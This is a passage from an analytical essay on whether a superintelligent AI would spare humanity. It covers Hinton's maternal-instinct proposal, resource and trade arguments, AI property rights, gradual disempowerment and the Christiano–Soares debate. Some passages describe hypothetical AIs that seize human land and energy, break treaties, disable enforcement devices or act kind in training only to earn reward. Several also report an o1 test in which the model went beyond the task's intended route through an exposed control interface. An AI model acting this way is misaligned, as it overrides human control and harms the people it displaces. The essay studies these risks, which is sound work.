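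If people favour their own species more than they favour intelligence, their record with animals is a precedent for a group putting itself first, not for the clever ruling the less clever. That isn't necessarily better for humans. Many of Caviola's participants thought every species should prioritise its own members, and an AI that learned this rule could put AIs first. Others thought humans were worth more, whoever was judging, and an AI that learned that would favour humans. Both views are common in the writing language models learn from, and researchers have begun testing which biases the models pick up.

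### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Livestock is the least convincing part of the analogy, because food accounts for nearly all of the 87.9 billion deaths and a superintelligence would not eat. It could perhaps use people as workers or research subjects, but machines might soon do the work better, and it would have no obvious reason to breed billions of humans for experiments.

Habitat loss is a better comparison. AIs would need electricity, materials and places to put their machines, and humans live where many of these things are. Humans are also warming the climate and melting sea ice that emperor penguins depend on, though people don't need that ice themselves. An AI might likewise tolerate conditions that would kill people, such as a much hotter climate, and so have less reason to avoid causing them.

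Humans can also say what they want, which penguins can't. They can explain that they would rather keep a valley than have a better one elsewhere, and they can argue, organise and point out inconsistencies. That should prevent harm caused by ignorance, but speech helps most when the listener already cares or has something to fear. People know without being told that pigs dislike pain, and still hurt them. Slaves could tell their owners exactly what was wrong with slavery, and many owners kept them anyway.

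The best reason to think humans might fare better under an AI than animals have under humans is that humans can influence the AI first. Developers choose how to train it, so they could try to make it protective, whereas chickens had no influence over how people evolved or what parents taught their children.

### Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton thinks developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI, because he doesn't believe that people can stay in charge. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail. Systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restriction, and could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace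 me," he said. He proposed maternal instincts because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

Hinton also explained why the instincts might last. In Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he predicts that most AI mothers would not want to remove the instincts, because they wouldn't want people to die. Sekatskaya's "Psychopathy Pill" example rests on the same reasoning. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Hinton expects the caring AIs to protect people from the rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. One of his slides said that an AI mother would want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He described the proposal as the best he could do so far.

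The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame it. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and says nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. According to illuminem, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, would hard-wire AI with "submission to humans" and "empathy". Hinton also wants AI to have empathy, but he expects attempts to keep it submissive to fail.

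*Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay by a mother of two, argues that maternal instinct is more like a phase than an endless supply of devotion, and that some mothers disguise domination as care. One commenter feared that even a perfect AI mother would infantilise humanity for the rest of its history. Another questioned whether babies are the only example of a creature getting a much cleverer one to look after it, since house cats get humans to feed and shelter them, largely by exploiting the same instinct. But owners often decide whether their cats can breed, so the example is not entirely reassuring.

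A good parent respects a child's own aims. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, by a father of three, describes trying to help his sons find their own way and reach their own goals, though he concedes that countless parents neglect their children. But children grow up, and most parents then stop deciding for them. If humans stayed far less capable than the AI, it might never find a reason to stop deciding for them.

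It is also unclear what developers would be copying. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* doubts that mothers have an innate maternal instinct. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist and reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on biology. Hinton could drop the word "maternal" and keep the idea, since he only needs an AI that cares more about people than about itself. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into producing such care in mothers. Developers would have to produce it by other means in a few years.

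Hinton said in 2025 that he didn't know how to make AI care about people on a technical level. In late May 2026, he said it was still possible, "but nobody's putting much effort into that" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He was still making the case in October, when IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* noted that researchers had no reliable method.

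*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes one early attempt. In a tiny simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, and an AI "child" can serve them or earn rewards by doing its own task. The child has two steps to answer a request, and the water is sometimes poisoned. At first, a "mother" network blocks harmful actions and trains the child to predict which actions are acceptable. After the mother network is removed, the child picks its favourite action from among those it predicts are acceptable. In a test that also covered what the child said to people, it caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

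Balogh also proved that a learner rewarded only for its own task will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm to others, so someone has to supply the care from outside. If that care only reduces the value of a harmful action, a large enough reward for the learner's own task will outweigh it, whereas a veto blocks the action however large the reward. In that respect, the veto is more like a right than Hume's kindness.

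These guarantees depend on a world small enough to describe with 27 kinds of situation, and on a veto that the child can't tamper with. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, which is the part of Hinton's idea that matters most for a system able to rewrite itself. In the water world, only poisoning someone or leaving them thirsty counts as harm, so overruling them does not.

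### A long, safe life with nothing to decide

Suppose Hinton's proposal succeeds. People live to 150 in good health, nobody is poor, and there hasn't been a murder for a century. People choose their meals, friends and hobbies, but the superintelligence decides how many children they may have, what laboratories work on and which laws apply. A woman called Marta asks to join a settlement on Mars. The AI estimates her risk of dying at 2%, kindly refuses, and builds her an excellent observatory instead.

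Marta has lost the chance to go to Mars, but the political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she had lost some freedom even if the AI had said yes. Pettit revived an old *republican* idea of freedom as *non-domination*, which means not living under anyone's unchecked power to interfere. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. The slave does as he likes all his life, but only because his master lets him. Marta, too, would be going to Mars only because the AI let her.

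A person in the AI's care can't demand reasons, appeal to anyone else or replace the AI with another. She might learn to ask only for things it tends to approve of. TechCentral.ie reports that Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton sees this as an advantage of the proposal, but a republican would object to the proposal for the same reason.

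*Welfarists*, who think that only how well lives go matters in itself, would doubt that a power the AI never uses makes any of Marta's days worse. Matthew Kramer, a critic of the republican view, imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole community but prefers to live alone in a cave. It seems odd to say that he makes his neighbours unfree. Welfarists can add that people have often governed themselves badly, and that someone whose children are alive because the AI prevented a war might not mind having had no vote on the decision.

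Welfarists can still object to parts of Marta's world. If a good life means getting what one wants, the AI has made hers worse by refusing to let her go. If it means pleasure, the observatory may make up for the refusal, and so might editing her so that she no longer wanted to go.

The welfarist answer is most persuasive if we assume the AI will always be kind, but people in Marta's world couldn't assume that. They would know only how it had behaved so far, and they would have no remedy if its goals drifted, so even someone who cared only about welfare would have a reason to want checks on it. Republicans would want checks in any case, but no improvement in the AI's attitude could provide them. A superintelligence with equal concern for everyone would dominate Marta just as much as a condescending one, unless somebody could still stop it.

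## Indifference, and the value of humans as trading partners or threats

Marta's superintelligence wanted her to live. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people but wanted more of almost anything else could gain by taking the land, water and sunlight they need, as the AI calculating pi took a town's river.

Optimists often reply that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky answered this argument with arithmetic in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

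### The price of a little sunlight

A very advanced AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors, which engineers call a Dyson sphere, and use all of its light. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap. That would cost it the share of sunlight that falls on Earth, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where *r*, Earth's radius, is 6.4 million metres and *d*, its distance from the Sun, is 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

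The comparison shows that the small size of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. In the formula *G* + *wH*, leaving the gap lowers *G* by less than a billionth. If *w* is zero, nothing makes up for that loss, so the AI closes the gap. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, because Arnault could spend $77 about 2.2 billion times before his money ran out, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend it on.

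The comparison with Arnault does not show that an AI wouldn't want to leave humans the sunlight they need. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and Yudkowsky says the example depends almost entirely on "if he wanted to". He thinks developers can't give a superintelligence such a wish, but that is a separate argument. If they could, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming takes much more, because crops capture only a small part of the light, but Earth would still have plenty.

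The Dyson sphere would also come late. A superintelligence would start on Earth, where the land, metals and power stations would at first be most of what it could reach, and sparing them might delay its expansion. And it would not have to choose between Earth and the rest of the solar system. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that it could harvest both the Sun and the living things on Earth.

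### Whether an AI would want that much

The resource argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting more than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is competition among developers. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or a start-up would keep trying.

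Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI on hard problems makes it tenacious. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because that is part of being good at winning.

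This is good evidence that companies will keep building tenacious AIs, but weaker evidence that any of them will want the Sun. Stockfish plays chess tenaciously but never tries to acquire a bigger computer. A company that sells an AI accountant wants it to work persistently on a tax return, but would consider it a failure if it seized the power grid to recheck the figures. Yudkowsky also argues that a goal with no limits is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort. If training produces a jumble of a hundred goals, he expects at least one to be unlimited.

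A single unlimited goal would be enough to make an AI's wants unlimited, even if its other goals were limited. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with human wants on its page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* People want only so much oxygen, but many would keep improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Even a limited want can use up spare resources, as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips.

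Some AIs might still be easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI wants only a top score on each task, and its developers promise to award one whenever they don't catch it undermining them. It values a top score at 1 and anything less at 0, so even a successful takeover would be worth no more than 1. If it is 99% sure that the developers will keep their promise, it gains by attempting a takeover only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. That could restrain an AI of middling strength very well. But a superintelligence might be that sure of winning, and it might prefer to control the scoring.

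An AI with limited wants could also kill people incidentally. If it wanted just a few solar systems' worth of material, it would probably begin digging on Earth. Humans would be safe from an indifferent AI only if its wants were small and it could meet them without disturbing anything humans need.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Humans might hope to pay for their sunlight by working. Economists have known since David Ricardo, two centuries ago, that a country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania:

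| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Time needed with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, and each country has 30 of both. Both countries gain at this price of two buns per hotdog because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a *comparative advantage* in hotdogs.

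If Freedonia is a superintelligence and Sylvania is humanity, the example seems to show that humans could earn a living through trade, but only on the assumption that Freedonia can't take what Sylvania has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that in Ricardo's model each side owns itself and may decline to trade. Trade saves Freedonia only one hour of work. If Sylvania's fields would save it two hours and it could seize them without effort or loss, it would gain more by doing so. Similarly, Europeans could grow richer by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them peacefully.

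The example also leaves out the cost of keeping the workers alive. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a farmer who has three acres to plough each day. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton of goods carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is worse at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

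American horses had benefited from earlier inventions. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business but created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines that could do nearly all of a horse's jobs instead reduced the demand for horses. According to Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, the United States had 27.3 million horses in 1920 and only about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960. The numbers fell even though hay had become much cheaper.

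The horses' owners weren't wholly indifferent to them. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of fondness. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

### Whether human work would pay for human food

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* stresses, it doesn't determine what the job pays. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that the chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive is 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125.

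The reasoning starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ,

where *A* is technology, *L* labour, *K* capital, such as factories, and *W* land, and the three exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output added by one more worker. If AIs can do any human job, they count as labour. When labour and capital both grow *m*-fold while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of *m*⁻ᶜ. With *c* at 0.1, a millionfold increase would cut wages to a quarter unless technology improved fast enough to compensate. Epoch AI thinks it might do so for many years but not forever, because physics limits how far technology can go. In the past, hunger put a floor under wages, since workers who earned too little died and labour became scarce again. AIs that needed less energy than a human would remove that floor.

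*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), is more optimistic than Epoch AI's forecast. It finds that wages would on average be higher than before such AI existed, although nobody could earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Labour's share of total income would still fall towards zero, because all human brains together perform at most about 10²⁸ operations per second and computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. The forecasts differ mainly because Restrepo assumes that an economy with ever more computing power and energy can do all its essential work, including feeding people, whereas Epoch AI assumes a fixed amount of land. Epoch AI's assumption seems more realistic in the long run, because people need land to grow food.

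Other economists think the comparison with horses is misleading. Albrecht says that getting from "tractors could do what horses did" to "horses became obsolete" takes several steps, each of which would have to hold for people too. *What about the horses* argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. It also predicts that AIs will be far better than humans at some jobs and only slightly better at others, which would leave humans something to specialise in. One commenter replied that a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive, so if an AI could do the same job better on 10 watts, an employer would run another AI instead of feeding a person, even in the jobs where humans came closest to matching AIs. The optimists' argument is good if AIs still need human help, but much weaker for a superintelligence with capable robots.

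People could also stop depending on wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off anyway, because they also have other income, such as investment returns. (The three run a company that aims to automate work.) Many people own no investments, though, and would need a government to share the gains with them. Even investors would be relying on AIs to respect their property rights.

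### Whether AIs would respect human property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks superintelligent AIs might respect human property, because they would need property law among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they mostly need their neighbours to obey the law, whatever else those neighbours value. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as with each other, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

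In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson asks why workers don't rob retirees, who couldn't stop them. He answers that the robbery would be hard to organise and would make the next one easier, so everyone would wonder who was next. Retirees also have friends, children and business partners who would suffer or object. Hanson therefore wants AIs to be as closely involved with humans as possible, borrowing, lending and trading through the same institutions. He notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

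Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would need to include humans in a system of property rights. On their book's website, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* notes that when a man takes eggs from a hen in his barn, his neighbours don't conclude that he will rob them next. AIs could similarly respect each other's property while taking that of humans. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted, and humans could do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of most of the world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. They expect the people of that city to change the law, though they can't say when.

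Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* defends a view close to Hanson's but sets out when it would fail. AIs would keep the existing property system only if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. They might switch to one in which only AIs, or only beings that are superhumanly good at coordinating, could own things. If a single AI quickly outgrew everyone else, there would be no other agents for it to alarm, and it wouldn't need the old system.

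The disagreement is largely about why robbery of the weak is rare today. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that humans are probably safe if law is stable for reasons that apply to any group of agents, such as the difficulty of organising a robbery. If law is stable because people feel sympathy or like to conform, AIs might not uphold it. Hanson's retirees have both kinds of protection, so we can't tell from their safety which kind matters more. AIs' fear of being robbed next would protect humans only if AIs saw no clear line between humans and themselves, but there is an obvious one.

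### Reasons to leave humans alone

An indifferent AI might still find humans useful. A thought experiment called the "parable of the bees" imagines bees in 10,000 BC who worry about how capable humans are becoming. If they had understood pollination, they could have predicted that humans would one day have a reason to keep bees alive. Perhaps humans, too, will do something that a superintelligence can't easily replace. But farmers rely on bees because they know of no cheaper way to pollinate most crops, and a superintelligence would be good at finding such alternatives.

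People also leave many animals alone because fighting them isn't worth the trouble. A swimmer who sees jellyfish, for example, goes to another beach. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to avoid humans as well as to kill them, so a smarter AI wouldn't obviously be more dangerous. But the swimmer has no other use for the jellyfish's water, whereas an AI could use humans' land and energy. Killing humans would free those resources, and avoiding them would not.

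In its early days, an AI would have a stronger reason to tolerate humans. People would staff the factories that made its chips and repair the grids that supplied its electricity. If it killed them before its robots could do their work, it would soon stop running. The AI would also have a good reason to end this dependence as soon as possible.

### The most a bargain can yield

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. As in Thompson's zinc example, even an indifferent AI would then have a reason to bargain with humans who could hurt it, but the humans could gain only a limited amount.

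Let *R* be the value to the AI of everything humans hold, and *C* the value it would lose by fighting to take it. If the AI is sure to win, fighting gets it *R* − *C*. If it settles and leaves humans with resources worth *x* to it, it gets *R* − *x*. It therefore prefers a settlement only if *x* is less than *C*, so humans can get at most *C*, however much they need.

Suppose humans hold 100 units of resources and need 20 to keep everyone alive. If the AI would lose 40 units by fighting them, a bargain could leave them with enough. Once it has better weapons and its own factories, it might lose only 5 by fighting, and the best bargain humans could get would support a quarter of them. If the AI's economy had grown enormously by then, an amount that was trivial to the AI might still support everyone. But in the early years it would have far fewer resources and could want nearly all of them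 to build more machines.

The AI's growing strength also makes a bargain hard to trust. If the AI signed a treaty when it would lose 40 by fighting, breaking the treaty becomes worthwhile when it would lose only 5. Humans could try to keep the AI's losses high, for example with a device that would automatically destroy something the AI needed if it broke the treaty. That would work until the AI found out how to disable the device.

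Being dangerous can also give the AI a reason to attack. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the second could be a real problem for the first. If *T* is the harm that the AI expects from leaving humans free to do such things, it prefers a settlement only when *x* is less than *C* − *T*. Missiles and laboratories raise both *C* and *T*, so they can make humans safer or less safe. Humans might do better by letting the AI inspect their chip factories, which would lower *T* without making humans much easier to conquer. An AI might prefer inspections to a war, at least while it would still lose something by fighting.

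### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to make peace worthwhile before AIs become that strong. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Salib discussed in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), they propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people. At present, an AI that cooperates with its developers gets nothing that the law protects, and the developers can retrain it or shut it down whenever they like. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which supports the proposal, describes the current situation as an arms race of mistrust, in which humans keep trying to outwit ever more capable AIs.

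Giving an AI rights could make it less likely to attempt a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 1,000 units to the AI, and a failed one nothing. If it expects nothing from peace, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If it can earn and keep 100 units by trading with humans, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. This holds even if the AI doesn't care about humans, as long as it wants things it can buy.

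One objection is that humans might not keep their side of the deal. If AIs became very rich, a parliament could vote to take their money. In a discussion of *Beyond Control*, a defender of the proposal replied that after enough rounds of trade, humans would lose more than they gained by confiscating AIs' wealth. That is plausible if governments think long-term, but they don't always do so when facing an election. Companies may also see little point in building AIs that keep their own earnings. Assadi answers that AIs with human-friendly goals would choose to give money to their creators, so companies would have a commercial reason to get those goals right.

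A more serious objection is that rights could help an AI prepare for a takeover. With money and contracts, it could lawfully rent computers, hire people and pay for lobbying. If that raised its chance of success from 5% to 20%, the takeover in the example would be worth attempting despite the 100 units from trade. *Consider granting AIs freedom* accepts that the idea appears risky and would probably be very unpopular at first. The arrangement also depends on humans having something to sell. Once their work was worth nothing to the AI, it would lose the gains from trade that gave it a reason to keep the peace.

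### Institutions that no longer need people

AIs that owned property would also command a growing part of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose power in this way even if no AI ever planned a takeover. Governments and markets serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the bigger reason is that these institutions can't run without people.

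People have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government needs its citizens to be healthy and educated enough to work and pay tax. If it drew its revenue from the profits of AI companies instead, it could neglect its citizens and stay rich. Firms that insisted on human supervision would lose business to firms that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AIs to take, which would make AIs harder to remove. Companies that profited from this could use the money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

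Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people remain well off but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live, even though the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough. Such AIs, working for competing firms, could still drive up the price of farmland.

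*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. A society whose institutions were failing its people might have strikes, riots or a financial crisis, any of which could interrupt the building of data centres. That would give people a chance to change course, if they still had some power by then.

It is also unclear how much a government's need for workers explains its kindness. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners and on disabled people who will never work. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and still listens to its voters. But it needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and tax inspectors, and its pensioners have children who work and vote. No government has yet been able to do without its people, so there is little evidence about how such a government would treat them. Kulveit and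 colleagues could be wrong about how it would behave, but citizens would have much less power to correct it than they have now. Citizens who want legal guarantees or a share in the ownership of AI are in a better position to demand them while their work is still needed.

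## Whether a very small amount of concern would keep humans alive

Once people have nothing to sell and can't fight back, an indifferent superintelligence has no reason to spare them. One that cared about them even slightly might spare them if that took few enough of its resources. Much of the disagreement over whether an AI takeover would kill everyone is about how likely an AI is to have this small concern, and whether it would be enough to keep people alive.

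### What sparing humans would cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the main disadvantage to an AI of keeping humans alive would be lost time. An AI that had taken over would probably want to expand its industry as fast as it could, and the side effects could make Earth uninhabitable. To keep people alive, it would have to slow down or move them somewhere safe, which Greenblatt thinks would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

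Delay would lose an AI some resources because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach, though this takes billions of years. If an AI lost access to them at a steady rate over ten billion years, it would lose one part in 120 billion during a month's delay. Greenblatt says only that the loss is probably well under a billionth of everything AIs could eventually reach. The sunlight that falls on Earth is a tiny fraction of one star's output, so it is negligible compared with the loss from delay.

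How much the AI would give up depends on what it preserves. It could run its industry at full speed, build shelters once it had enough factories, pause while it moved people in, and then carry on even if this boiled the oceans. Leaving Earth in good condition would take longer, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping them only as *uploads*, digital minds that continue their thoughts and memories on a computer. That might take about a trillionth. Once people were safe, giving them a star to live around would add almost nothing to the resources used.

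The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave similar figures in a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans, and that sparing them would delay it by "more like a month than a year". A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and a billionth is about $100,000.

### When the price goes up

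These estimates assume a patient AI. If an AI instead values everything 1% less for each month it has to wait, a month's delay loses it 1% of all it hopes for. That is ten million times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth, and a small concern for humans won't be enough to make the AI accept it. Greenblatt points out that impatience also has an advantage for humans, because an impatient AI gains less from a slow takeover and has more reason to accept a deal that benefits it immediately.

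Rivalry between AIs could increase what each would lose by sparing humans, even if all of them were patient. If two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and only one pauses for a month to protect people, the share of the one that pauses falls from a half to a third. Both would lose almost nothing if they paused together, but each would need to trust the other to do it. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to pull ahead so quickly that there would be no long struggle over resources. An AI would therefore lose less by sparing humans in Soares's scenario than in Christiano's, although Soares is the more pessimistic of the two.

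An AI might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. A company's directors might all gladly give a cent to save a swallows' nest in a barn, and the company might still demolish the barn because nobody's job includes checking for nests. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely in an AI managing a huge industrial expansion.

An AI that cares only weakly about human survival may not devote any fixed share of its resources to it. A commenter on Redwood's *Notes* imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would give up 8 million stars to save eight billion people. Our galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars, so the AI would let everyone die if sparing them meant giving up even one galaxy of that size. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that will give up a small *share* of its resources for human survival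 however rich it becomes. People often have preferences like this, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. An AI that simply wanted as much of something as possible would not set aside a share for humans in this way.

### Christiano's case for expecting some kindness

Christiano asks how anyone can be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to weaker beings. Humans are the only observed species of their intelligence, and he thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on helping existing weaker creatures get what they want. Someone who expects AIs to spend less than a trillionth therefore expects them to be at least a million times less kind than humans.

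Humans seem to spend far more than a millionth of their resources on other species if conservation counts, because it takes about 0.15% of world output, or 1,500 millionths. But people protect forests and fisheries partly because they need them, and factory farming shows how much suffering many will accept for cheap meat. Christiano's claim allows for factory farming, since he says that people kill cows to get something they want but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily trivial gain.

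He then argues that a mind with many different preferences has many chances of being kind. Suppose each of an AI's preferences independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a preference for the good of weaker beings. The chance that the AI has at least one such preference is about 1% if it has ten preferences, 63% if it has a thousand, and over 99% if it has 5,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the preferences arising independently. If a single training process shapes all of them and never produces kindness, a thousand preferences give no more chance of kindness than one. The same arithmetic also makes unwelcome preferences likely. An AI with thousands of wants might enjoy having power over people, or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre. Christiano accepts that an AI could have such wants and that they could outweigh a tiny amount of kindness. He thinks spite is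 less likely in AIs than in humans, because it would rarely have helped them in training.

He also argues that hardly anything would remove the trait. Evolution and training both tend to eliminate traits that get in the way of success, but one that uses a billionth of an agent's resources barely does. Selection might continue after a takeover if AIs kept building successors that competed with one another. Greenblatt replies that a slightly kind AI could still do whatever it took to stay in power, so it wouldn't have to lose to a ruthless one. If both are right, whether AIs have a small concern for humans depends on quirks of how their minds develop, which are hard to predict with confidence.

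### Whether human kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans became kind through a series of accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on their book's website, they suggest that early humans needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was for each to use their own brain as a model of other people's. The model wasn't separate from their own feelings, so someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe winces. They compare expecting empathy in an AI to expecting blood in a robot arm, because an AI doesn't start out with a humanlike brain to use as a model. It has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself, and it could predict a cry of pain perfectly without anything like a wince.

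They think culture added further accidents, such as the Christian belief that everyone has equal status before God, which helped end most slavery. Soares had argued earlier, in *Niceness is unnatural*, that kindness helped our ancestors find allies, but that a reputation for honesty or a mind others could read could have done so too.

Christiano answers that training could also make AIs kind, because they learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for doing things people like. He sees no reason to think this training favours kindness less than the pressures on early humans, who had stronger incentives to be unkind. He also doubts that humans are kind only by mistake, because their brains are too crude to tell one sort of creature from another. People can distinguish relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, and they still care a little about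 all of them.

The number of accidents that contributed to human kindness may even support Christiano's side. He counts about ten in Yudkowsky's account, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. If each of these separately made humans a little kinder, minds with a different history would probably have some other causes of kindness. This would not follow if kindness required all ten at once, but Christiano sees no sign that it does.

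Perhaps humans single out kindness as a trait that minds naturally develop only because they turned out kind themselves. Christiano thinks this would be a fair objection to someone who expected AIs to love art because humans do. But any species about to build a superintelligence, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans didn't choose the question because of their own character.

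One argument on the other side did impress him. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If kindness is a handicap in training, enough training will remove it. Reasoning about how to get reward could take its place. In the simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning studied in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes a system more likely to end up reasoning this way, even if it seldom did so at first. Such an AI might behave kindly throughout training just because doing so earned reward. The model is too simple to show how often this would happen in practice, but it suggests how an AI could seem kind without having even a small concern for humans.

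### Caring in ways that people would not want

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way, people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are a great many ways to "care" about weak agents, and that most wouldn't give those agents a life they wanted.

If the AI used the trillionth of its resources it devotes to humans to grant wishes, a grieving man might wish never to feel sad again and lose the ability to miss his wife. A sixteen-year-old might wish to believe forever in a philosophy she discovered last month. Soares expects that only the most careful and conscientious people would make wishes that left them alive and well. A baby can't make a considered wish, so the AI would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

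Soares also doubts that humans have the kind of concern Christiano attributes to them. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would sooner try to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than simply give them what they wanted. If he is right, humans are not an example of minds that help weaker beings on those beings' own terms, and Christiano's argument has no other observed example.

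Christiano replies that people who want to help usually ask, and they try something else if the creatures they are helping hate the help. He imagines a weaker species wondering what humans will do when they arrive. One member thinks humans may care just enough to leave the species a trillionth of the universe and let it get on with its life. Another is certain that humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live, and will change it in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano thinks that only some utilitarians would help in such an unwelcome way. Most people have some respect for others' autonomy, and a helper can notice that a species doesn't want to die without working out what it would want after ideal reflection.

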